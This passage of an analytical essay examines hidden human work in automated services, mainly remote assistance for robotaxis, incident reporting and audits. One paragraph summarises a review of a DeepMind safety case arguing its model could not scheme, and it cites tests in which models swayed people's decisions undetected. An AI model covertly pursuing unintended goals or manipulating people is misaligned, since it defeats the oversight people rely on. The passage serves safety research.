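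The standard is much less helpful for showing that people do their part well. It assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, and it gives no safety credit for people who drive, supervise or teleoperate it. For other roles, the developer must identify what people contribute, but the standard doesn't cover the details of how to ensure that they do it acceptably. Training and licenses earn credit only if they provide objective evidence of ability.

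The dispute over whether remote agents are drivers therefore affects the safety case. If an agent's answer about a traffic light counts as part of driving, a developer cannot take credit for it under UL 4600. If it counts as assistance, the developer must include it in the safety case, but the standard gives no detailed method for showing that the answers are good.

One of UL's examples also helps explain the San Francisco failure. A developer excludes snow from its vehicle's operating conditions, then argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly, and that this will happen rarely enough for the extra risk to be acceptable. The same reasoning might justify a car that occasionally stops at a dark traffic light. The argument is much weaker when many cars stop in the same area on the same evening, because an ambulance driver who can get around one car may not be able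 to get around several.

ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can be from inside the company. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, writes in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. An assessor could confirm that the hospital's case gives a source for its 10% figure and still not learn that the hospital's own pharmacists miss 95%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly leaves out cases where a person acts as a safeguard, which it lists as an important problem outside its scope.

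*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). One step in the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under the same oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

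The reviewers objected that the case gave no details of this oversight, such as who would review the model's work, what they could block or how quickly they could step in. They also challenged the premise, citing the security company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody had hidden anything. And in Google DeepMind's own tests, models had swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

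Google DeepMind had listed some of these weaknesses itself. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or only as research. An exploratory paper can reasonably leave the reviewers' duties vague, but a company needs to spell them out if it relies on those reviewers when it deploys a model.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state whether a safety case covers the model alone, the model with its tools, or the whole arrangement, including the people who oversee it. They also recommend that developers say which changes would invalidate the case and provide evidence that the controls actually operated, such as records of real runs. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want safety cases to report measurements taken over time under realistic working conditions. Yorke analyzed 37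 British and EU guidance documents on AI in public services and found that organizations are expected to provide testing and oversight but are not consistently asked to report how outputs reach human reviewers.

### Does only the whole system matter?

A patient who gets the right dose has little reason to care whether software or a person got it right. The vendor could say that 0.74% is the true error rate of the service the hospital bought, and that asking how the software would do alone is like asking how an airliner would do without its pilots. This argument is largely right. Regulators approve airliners on the understanding that pilots will fly them, and nobody considers that deceptive. Waymo's record of more than 100 million miles is likewise good evidence about how its cars and remote staff perform together, at the staffing levels and in the conditions in which those miles were driven.

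But an airliner's approval specifies a minimum crew, pilots have to pass regular checks, and an airline can't fly a two-pilot plane with one pilot because the other is ill. The vendor's 0.74% figure would be just as legitimate if the vendor told the hospital that staff check 70% of doses and catch 90% of the errors in those doses, kept measuring both rates, and reassessed the product when either one fell. If the vendor doesn't tell the hospital about the staff, the hospital has no reason to worry when the vendor lays off half of them.

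The share of work that people check can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Yorke applied one rule to all eight GPT-4o setups, which would send any answer scoring below 0.99 to a person. Depending on the setup, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers. Nobody reviewed the flagged answers, so the experiment does not show which setup would have been most accurate after review. But it does show that a vendor could rewrite a prompt and lose nearly all its human checks while the review rule in its safety case stayed the same. A safety case based on the whole system's results should therefore give a range for the share that people check, and the vendor should retest the product whenever the share leaves that range.

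## How the gap misleads the investigation of incidents

To prevent the next accident, an investigator has to establish who or what made the decisive choices, what information was available, and who could have stopped the result. A choice is decisive if a different one would have prevented the accident, so one accident can have several. Suppose a hospital patient receives ten times the right dose of a drug. If the software calculated the dose, the software needs fixing. If one of the vendor's hidden workers typed it in, updating the software may not prevent another overdose. If the pharmacist who approved it had three seconds to look, hiring a different pharmacist won't help much.

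Accounts of an accident omit workers whose labor is hidden and include nominal reviewers who had little influence on what happened. Either problem can lead investigators to the wrong cause.

### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 AM on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

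An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

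Someone who knew only that the car had stopped and then driven on would probably blame the software, while someone who knew only about the exchange with Michigan would probably blame the agent. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not published what the agent saw or how long the agent looked. Missing bright red lights in a clear video would be careless, but it would be much easier to excuse if the picture was blurred or was a still image taken between two flashes. If the agent could see the other cars driving past, they may also have made the bus look as if it wasn't loading.

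The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean that either part is false. It also covers only facts about the bus, although the car's next move depends on whether it is safe to go. An agent who can't make out any lights might answer "No" to the question on the screen, but would hesitate to answer "Yes" to "Is it safe to pass this bus?" This explanation is plausible, but it would need support from the agent's own account or from a test of both wordings on other agents.

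Neither explanation accounts for why the car acted on the answer. The car had stopped by itself, so its software presumably had some evidence of a loading bus. Suppose the software put the chance of a loading bus at 80%, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, 800 involve a loading bus, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 40 of them. In the other 200, they correctly answer "No" 190 times. So 40 of the 230 "No" answers, or 17%, would send a car past a bus that is picking up children. If the software had put the chance at 20%, the share would be 10 in 770, or 1.3%.

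Software that weighed the answer against its own evidence would keep the car stopped in the first case, or ask a second agent. Waymo says its software can reject advice, and the software's estimates before and after the answer would show whether it had reason to do so here. If the software rejected every "No", asking would be pointless. But a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" delays the car for a minute or so, so it makes sense to require more evidence for a "No".

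The most useful place to look for a fix is therefore the point where the car accepts the agent's answer, because a second check there would help whether the agent was careless, misled by the wording or working from a bad picture.

Senator Markey's office had criticized Waymo for using agents in the Philippines without US driver's licenses, but the agent who gave this answer was in Michigan. Moving all the work to the United States would therefore not have prevented this incident, though one case can't show that agents in the two countries are equally accurate.

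### Did the software fix work?

In December 2025 Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update meant to stop them from passing school buses after first slowing or stopping. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

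The January incident suggests one way a software fix could fall short. The car had already detected enough to stop, so better bus recognition would help only if the car then stopped querying an agent or stopped acting on a wrong answer. NHTSA therefore has to separate the incidents in which an agent answered a question from those in which the software proceeded on its own. Treating them all as one software defect could lead to another update that fixes only part of the problem.

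The counts need similar care. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) lists 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six reported in Atlanta, along with Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. But Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras that catch offenders, while the Atlanta reports depended on someone noticing. The difference between 19 and six is therefore poor evidence that the cars behave worse in Austin. Waymo's cars could also have broken the law since March without getting a citation.

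Koopman asks whether the cars had been passing buses all along or only began to in the fall of 2025. If the behavior was new, he argues, the safety record from earlier miles came from different software and did not predict it. A change in the agents' screens or instructions could also produce new behavior even if the software stayed the same, so an investigator needs the history of the screens and instructions as well as the software. Koopman warns against guessing the cause before the NTSB publishes its report, which he expected to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding.

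Eleven days after the Austin incident, another Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. In NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Novi appears only after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the curb. A database that recorded only "remote agent involved" would put the two events in the same category, although the agent's answer preceded the car's decision in Austin and the agent in the Santa Monica case had no recorded part in the crash.

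### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

The public learned about the agent in the Austin case within two months, but took much longer to learn that people had been driving some of Tesla's robotaxis when they crashed. Companies that operate automated vehicles must report certain crashes to NHTSA and include a *narrative*, a written description of what happened. For most of a year Tesla withheld every narrative as confidential business information, while other operators published theirs. It released all 17 in May 2026, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported.

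In July 2025, a car stopped at the side of a street in Austin and would not move forward. The safety monitor on board asked for help, and a remote operator took over and steered the car left over the curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds are within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey.

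Sorting the 17 narratives by what they describe gives a rather different picture from the bare count:

| What happened, by Tesla's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla hit something while its software was driving | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into something | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road and hit the Tesla | 1 |

Tesla wrote these descriptions, so they may favor the company. Even so, withholding them had made its software look worse, because the public had seen all 17 as crashes of an automated system. It had also hidden the fact that people were driving in two of them.

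A third such crash became public in July. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, a car had stopped on a dead-end road in May and needed help getting out. Tesla wrote that the car entered a grassy slope while its system "was being supported remotely". The car then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the "remote assistance operator" continued to recover it. This was the first report in which Tesla listed the operator as remote.

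The wording leaves some doubt about whether the software or the operator was steering when the car left the road. Recovering a car from a slope sounds like driving, and Electrek reads it that way, but "supported" could mean that the software steered off the road and the operator took over afterward. If the operator had driven onto the grass, the whole crash was a human driving error. Tesla uses "assistance" for both possibilities, so it is impossible to tell which one happened.

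### What the federal form records

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The Waymo car in Austin didn't hit anything, so the incident didn't count as a crash. NHTSA can still investigate such events, but it has to learn about them some other way. It learned about this one largely because the school district's buses had cameras.

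In the form's field for the automation system in use, a company must report the highest level of automation engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ends. This keeps a crash in the data even if the software handed over control a second before impact. A crash in which a remote operator hits a fence is also correctly reported as having the automated system engaged if the software was on 20 seconds earlier. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) finds it notable that Tesla reported its system as "verified engaged" in every crash under remote driving. The 30-second rule could explain that without any misreporting.

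The rule may also exclude a crash. If a remote operator drives slowly for 40 seconds before hitting something, and the company treats its software as switched off during that time, the order does not require a report.

A separate field records the type of driver or operator, which should show whether a person was involved. A June 2025 version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines options that include "In-Vehicle", "Remote", a combination of the two, "None" and "Unknown". But "Remote" covers anyone outside the vehicle capable of "remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". The same entry therefore fits both a Tesla employee steering a car into a fence and a Waymo agent answering a question. It could also fit an agent who was available but did nothing.

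Tesla did not use the entry at all for its first two crashes under remote driving. Before the Houston report, it had either left the field blank or listed only a person in the car. Motorhead counted five such crashes by late November 2026 and found that two still had no remote operator in the field. The table compares what someone would have learned from the narratives and from the field alone:

| Published by | Tesla crash reports | Remote driving, by narrative | Remote operator, by field |
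|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| November 2026 | 43 | 5 | 3 |

An analyst counting entries in a spreadsheet can easily mistake a blank for "None". Suppose a company files 40 reports, of which three list a remote operator, 27 list something else and ten leave the entry blank. Counting the blanks as "no remote operator" gives a share of 7.5%, while leaving them out gives 10%. If all ten incidents with blank entries involved a remote operator, the share would be 32.5%. The true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%, and the company could narrow that range by filling in the blanks.

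NHTSA's instructions require companies to complete every field. They allow companies to claim confidentiality for the narrative but not for the type of operator. If Tesla had filled in the operator field properly, the public could have learned that a remote operator was involved even while the narratives were secret. In the order, NHTSA asks companies to correct errors they discover. For the more serious crashes only, it also lists changes that automatically require an updated report. That list includes new information for the narrative but not new information about the operator.

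Changes to the rules can also alter the totals. Since June 2025, a crash without serious consequences need not be reported if the damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the automated one. In *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), AAMVA objects that a pattern of minor crashes may reveal a defect early, even when someone else was at fault. The change matters less for the Tesla cases, because a crash in which the car hits a fence or a stump by itself must still be reported, even if the damage is slight. But a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could come from the new threshold instead of better driving.

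### Crashes without a denominator

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is bound to be true, because successful interventions don't produce crash reports. The five reported crashes, often at walking pace, would be a terrible record for 50 remote takeovers, but for 50,000 they would mean that one takeover in 10,000 ended in a crash. Tesla does not publish the number of takeovers, as Electrek also notes.

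Even the number of takeovers would need interpretation. Remote operators take over cars that are already stuck in alleys or facing barricades, so their crash rate per mile will probably be higher than the software's on ordinary streets. A fair comparison would measure how often the software and remote operators each hit something in similar situations, such as backing out of a dead end.

The same problem affects figures for whole fleets. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for either, so journalists have to find the mileage elsewhere. In February, Fortune (2026) used 14 Tesla crashes over about 800,000 miles to report a crash rate eight times that of the average American driver. Tesla's crash narratives were still secret, so readers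 could not tell how many of the 14 involved a parked object, another driver's mistake or a remote operator.

Ordinary drivers' crash rates include crashes that someone else caused, so removing those from the robotaxis' record would not by itself make the comparison fair. The crashes also have to be comparable in severity. A robotaxi company has to report that its car brushed a chain at 6 mph if that did any damage, but a private driver who does the same may tell nobody.

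### Blame that falls on the supervisor

In Tesla's early reports, the software appeared responsible for what people had done. People can also be blamed for a system's failure when they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

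Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators received much of the blame although their instruments had misled them about a stuck valve. Their decisions contributed to the accident, but an investigator who stopped at "operator error" would have left the misleading instruments in place.

The best-known self-driving car case is harder to judge. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise the software. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

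The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the danger, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. It was also designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

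Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez does not fit Elish's definition perfectly, because she had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that sets in when automation nearly always works. Uber had relied on her supervision as its main safeguard without making sure it was happening. The company bears much of the responsibility for not noticing that her supervision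 had become nominal.

Both Vasquez and Uber could therefore have prevented the crash. Vasquez could have braked. Uber could have kept the second operator, left the Volvo's automatic braking on, or checked whether its operators were watching the road. Punishing Vasquez did not address Uber's choices, although Uber suspended its tests after the crash and later changed its procedures.

The agent in Michigan could end up in a position similar to Vasquez's, despite having no brake pedal. "Human error" would accurately describe the answer "No", but it would let Waymo retrain or dismiss one person without changing the question or how its software treats the answer.

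### What an incident record should contain

The Austin and Tesla cases suggest what a company should keep so that investigators can tell these causes apart.

| What to record | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| The time of every step, on one clock | How long the agent in Michigan looked at the bus |
| The exact question and the answers on offer | Whether the agent could have answered "unsure" |
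| The images the agent saw, at the same quality | Whether the flashing lights were visible |
| The software's own estimate before and after the answer | Whether the car had reason to doubt the "No" |
| Who or what controlled steering and speed at each moment | Who drove onto the grass in Houston |
| Everyone who could have intervened, and how | Whether Tesla's safety monitors could have stopped the remote operators |
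| The versions of the software and of the staff's instructions | Whether the recall update applied to questions about buses |

A hospital investigating a wrong dose would need to know what dose the software proposed, what the pharmacist could see, how long she had, and whether she could reject it. Her signature records almost none of this. A detailed record also protects a company whose software really did the work. It might have helped Builder.ai's engineers rebut the story that 700 people were posing as the company's AI.

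Much of this can stay confidential. Investigators may need video of a street or the name of an agent, but the public usually doesn't. NHTSA could improve its public data a good deal by replacing the single operator field with separate fields for who was driving at impact, whether a remote worker's input had changed what the vehicle did, and how many seconds before impact it did so. Those fields would distinguish a Waymo agent's bad answer from a Tesla operator's bad steering, and both from a 911 call an agent made after the crash.

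Companies also need to keep the records before they know anything has gone wrong. When the agent in Michigan answered "No", the Waymo car drove on without hitting anything, and the session would have looked like any other successful request for help. If a company saves records only after a collision, the record of a session like this one may be gone by the time a school district checks its cameras.

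## Audits that detect undisclosed human work

An auditor can start looking for hidden workers with only a customer account. The company's logs and invoices would be stronger evidence, but she normally needs a contract, a legal order or the company's consent to see them. Suspicious results from testing the service as a customer can justify asking for that access.

### Response times

People work more slowly than software, and they fall behind when too few are on shift. Suppose an auditor sends an expense app a mix of clean and crumpled receipts on an ordinary Tuesday, then sends a similar mix on a public holiday in the country where she suspects the workers live. The table shows what she might find under two explanations.

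| Typical wait | If people read the crumpled receipts | If software reads everything but its servers are overloaded on the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Clean receipts, Tuesday | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Clean receipts, holiday | 3 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crumpled receipts, Tuesday | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Crumpled receipts, holiday | 400 seconds | 15 seconds |

A staff shortage delays only the receipts that people read, while overloaded servers delay them all. She could also send 200 crumpled receipts at once. Ten workers who need two minutes per receipt would take 40 minutes, whereas a cloud service can often add computers much faster than that. A delay might still have an innocent explanation, such as a slower model with limited capacity that handles only the difficult receipts.

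This test can miss a company that schedules its staff well. Waymo's letter to Markey lists typical shifts of 5 AM to 2 PM, 1 PM to 10 PM and 9 PM to 6 AM. Each overlaps the next by an hour, so shift changes need not cause delays. A provider could also delay its software's answers to match a person's response time. The auditor should use accounts that the company can't link to her, since Nate allegedly kept a list of potential investors whose orders workers were to complete promptly.

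### Outages

An outage can expose hidden workers by cutting them off while the software keeps running. A natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of purchases at Nate, which might have led a customer to ask why a disaster there would delay an AI. San Francisco's blackout showed how long Waymo's cars could wait for a remote agent, although Waymo had already disclosed that it had them.

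An outage can disrupt a service for reasons other than a shortage of workers. A disaster can damage a data center as well as a call center, and a robotaxi may stop at an intersection where the traffic lights are out because other cars are blocking it. The auditor therefore has to find out which parts of the service kept working. If the app still read clean receipts at its usual speed, a shortage of workers becomes a more likely explanation for the disruption.

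Some companies can lose staff without customers noticing. Waymo automatically reassigns work if one of its four remote centers fails. Zoox says that when its remote staff are too busy, it will put fewer robotaxis into service, call in more staff or move sessions to another center. A passenger might wait longer for a ride but would not see a stalled car.

### Job advertisements, contractors and workers

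A job advertisement can reveal what workers do, when and where. Deadlines are especially useful. Labeling pictures for training can usually be left until the next day, so an advertisement for night staff who must answer within ten seconds suggests that a customer is waiting. An advertisement can't show how often the staff step in, and the company may have planned the job for a product it never launched. Searching under the company's name can also miss workers hired through vendors. Waymo oversees its agents in the Philippines through vendors, so an advertisement for that work might not mention Waymo.

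Contractor records can show who supplied the labor. The Expensify receipts on Mechanical Turk were strong evidence because they showed the work itself. A contract for hundreds of workers is much weaker evidence, since it may cover customer support, labeling or, as at Builder.ai, work the company openly sells as human.

Workers can explain what the contracts leave out. An auditor should ask them whether a customer was waiting, what appeared on their screens, and what would have happened if they had done nothing. One worker sees only a small part of the operation and may remember an older version of the product. Similar accounts from workers who have never met are more convincing, especially when backed by dated screenshots. Even honest workers can be wrong if their employer doesn't tell them how much of the work is automated.

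### What 70 remote agents could do

If a company publishes its headcount, an auditor can estimate the most help its workers could give. Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time and that its cars drove more than four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so the agents work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours:

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

If a session takes 30 seconds, an agent who is never idle completes 120 an hour, or one session for every 2.8 miles driven. If agents spend only 10% of their time in sessions, there is one for every 28 miles. The result depends heavily on the average length of a session and how busy agents are, and Waymo publishes neither.

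| Average session | Miles per session if agents are busy 100% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 5.7 | 28 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 23 | 113 |

The headcount limits how often agents can help, but we can't tell from it how often they do. Seventy people couldn't secretly drive the whole fleet. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, so even at 30 mph almost 800 cars would be moving at once. But Waymo's cars could still need as much help as Cruise's did in 2023, when a session began every four to five miles. With 30-second sessions, Waymo's agents could match that rate by working about 63% of the time.

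Quick replies also don't show that the agents are mostly idle. If 70 agents handle 30-second sessions and requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one second when the agents are busy 90% of the time. The real wait would be longer, because demand has peaks and Waymo sends each request only to agents with the right certification.

The calculation leaves out the many requests that Waymo says its software resolves before they take up an agent's time. It also treats all 70 agents as available for routine questions, although some belong to the team that handles collisions and towing.

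Waymo could replace this estimate with a measurement. It already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and it measures how long agents take to handle each one. Zoox monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are.

### Tracing tasks through the logs

An auditor with access to a company's systems can count human actions directly. Interiano told Markey that Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and that it links the session to the specialist's user ID. May Mobility adds every agent proposal to the vehicle's log and records agents' screens throughout their shifts.

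The auditor should pick finished tasks at random and trace each one back through every account that accessed it before the customer received the result. She should not start from the company's own list of sessions, since hidden work may be missing from it. If she traces 300 tasks and finds no human action in any of them, she can be 95% confident that people acted on less than about 1% of all tasks. She also needs the original records, because a company can edit a summary or restrict access to it. Nate's founder allegedly restricted access to a dashboard.

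A company's logs can omit work that people do in another company's system or through an account labeled as software. Presto at first sold a supplier's product without knowing in detail how much human help it needed, so an audit of Presto's own logs might have found very little of that work.

A worker's name can also appear in the log when the worker didn't contribute to the answer. The worker may have opened a receipt to label it after the customer had the answer, or opened it and done nothing. An auditor could identify the first case from accurate timestamps and the second from a record of what the worker entered. If such records exist for the disputed reviews at Amazon's Just Walk Out stores, an auditor could work out how many happened before the customer was billed.

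### Comparing wages with the amount of work

Suppose a vendor of drive-through software says that 95% of its 100,000 monthly orders need no human help. If a worker takes two minutes per order, the other 5,000 orders need about 167 hours of work. But the vendor's invoices show that it paid a call center for 3,400 hours, enough for 102,000 orders. This suggests workers may be handling every order.

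Invoices can reveal work missing from the logs, since contractors have reason to bill for it. They don't show unpaid help or help from people paid by someone else, such as a restaurant employee who corrects an order at the counter.

The vendor might reply that the call center spends most of its hours labeling recordings or waiting for emergencies. The auditor can then compare the center's hours with order volume over several months. If hours double when orders double, that suggests people handle a fixed share of the orders, while hours that barely change suggest standby staff. Labeling can also grow with sales, so she may still need timesheets that separate it from live work.

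### Switching off the human channel

The most direct test is to disconnect the workers and measure how well the product works without them. For the receipt scanner in the first section, the share of correct entries would fall from 99% to 85%. This result would disprove any claim by the company that software alone achieved 99%.

A one-day trial misses help that people gave earlier, such as adjusting Nate's bots to a particular store's website the week before. It also misses failures that come later, when the store changes its site. The auditor should repeat the test after some weeks, without announcing the date far in advance. A task can also fail for an innocent reason, if designers made the software wait for a person as a precaution when it could have continued correctly.

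An auditor could test companies' claims about what happens when a vehicle loses contact with their staff by cutting the connection on a closed course. Doing so in heavy traffic with passengers aboard a robotaxi would be reckless. Aurora says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck would perform a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. The auditor should count safe stops separately from completed trips, since a truck can stop safely and still need people to finish its route.

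On public roads, the company could keep the human help in place and record the software's planned action just before each answer arrived. Comparing that plan with what the car did next would show how often the answer changed the car's behavior. It would not show how the car would have performed over the following minutes without the answer, so the closed course is still useful.

### Four numbers to publish

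Outsiders would need to investigate less if providers published four counts: requests for help, requests that a person answered, answers that changed what happened, and cases of direct human control. Each count needs a denominator, such as miles for a car, purchases for a shopping app or chores for a household robot. The table gives invented figures for a robotaxi company and for the receipt scanner from the first section.

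| Count | Robotaxis, per 1,000 miles | Receipt scanner, per 1,000 receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 100 | 300 |
| Requests a person answered | 10 | 300 |
| Answers that changed what happened | 4 | 140 |
| Direct human control | 0.02 | 0 |

A critic could use the first count alone to say, accurately, that these robotaxis request help every ten miles, and the company could use the last count alone to advertise, just as accurately, that the same fleet drives 50,000 miles between human interventions.

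The third count should include every answer after which the vehicle did something it would not otherwise have done at that moment. A Motional agent's approval of the car's own plan can therefore count, even though the plan stays the same, because the car might not have moved without it. For the receipt scanner, the count would include each entry that a worker corrected. Direct control would mean typing in a whole receipt without using the software's attempt.

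As Koopman warned, a company could lower its request rate by programming its cars to request help less readily, so the four counts should appear alongside incidents in which a car proceeded when it should have requested help.

### The companies' objections

Waymo's trade-secret objection is partly valid, since a falling rate of requests per mile reveals engineering progress. But a quarterly total for the whole fleet would reveal much less than a breakdown by city, cause and software version. Waymo also publishes narratives of its crashes, which show competitors some of the situations its cars handle badly. If every company had to publish the same totals, no company would have to disclose information that its rivals could keep secret.

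Companies could give a regulator the finer detail in confidence. Waymo objected to putting it in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". Aurora offered Markey's office a private briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other ways to address his concerns. Given these offers, confidential disclosure seems a workable compromise, as long as the public still gets the totals. Markey's office argues that people deserve to know how often the vehicles rely on human guidance, given the companies' bold claims about safety.

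California's experience partly supports May Mobility's objection that the companies' numbers can't be compared. The state used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode switched off. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, questioned whether those counts were a valid measure of safety. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since dropped the requirement, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the counts included routine and precautionary interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

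The DMV still counts some takeovers, however. It now asks for cases in which a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. Regulators could treat remote sessions the same way, defining the events before counting them. They could start from the SAE standard's definitions of remote assistance and remote driving, which the DMV adopted after companies asked for them.

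Even with a common definition, a freeway truck's numbers would not be comparable with a downtown shuttle's, because the shuttle meets far more double-parked cars per mile. The safest use of the numbers is to compare a company with itself over time, on similar roads.

### What the 2026 rules and bills require

California approved new rules for automated vehicles on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the rules for testing, requires the safety case for a driverless vehicle to describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. The company must also send photographs of the equipment that its remote staff use, such as keyboards, joysticks or steering wheels. A photograph of a steering wheel would be evidence against a claim that the staff only give advice.

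Companies with driverless testing permits must also report their mileage and their "vehicle immobilizations" every month. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. The company must state whether it used remote assistance to try to free the car, and whether a remote driver eventually moved it.

These reports would give the state part of the fourth count, direct control, but not the first three, because a car that continues by itself after an agent's advice is not immobilized. The DMV will therefore learn of remote assistance mainly when it fails. The reports for test vehicles also don't cover Waymo's paid rides, since a testing permit does not allow a company to charge passengers. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the new rules don't change the California Public Utilities Commission's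 separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

San Francisco's transport agency asked the DMV to collect monthly data on how fast remote staff answer emergency responders (SFMTA, 2025). Since July 2026, companies applying for driverless testing permits have had to certify that staff will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. This certification is weaker evidence than a record of actual waiting times, especially given that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call during the blackout. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a further rule that October, with penalties for cars that block responders for more than 30 minutes. The rule gives companies a reason to employ enough remote staff but doesn't require them to disclose what those staff do.

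Texas has also tightened its rules. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) links the attention on autonomous vehicles to incidents such as a Waymo car that tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight among the new requirements. It doesn't mention a requirement to count remote sessions, but it is a brief news summary and the rules may still include one.

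Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in the Senate in January 2026, six months after Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in the House. The bill would require NHTSA to collect data on automated vehicles' mileage, unplanned stops and involvement in injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The mileage data would make it possible to calculate crash rates, which current crash data don't allow. But unplanned stops are a poor proxy for the number of remote sessions, because a car can request help while moving and may not need it when it stops.

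Mullin proposed another bill in July. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes its standard procedures for vehicles that meet emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures. Markey has promised separate legislation on remote assistants. He has also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices, according to *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026).

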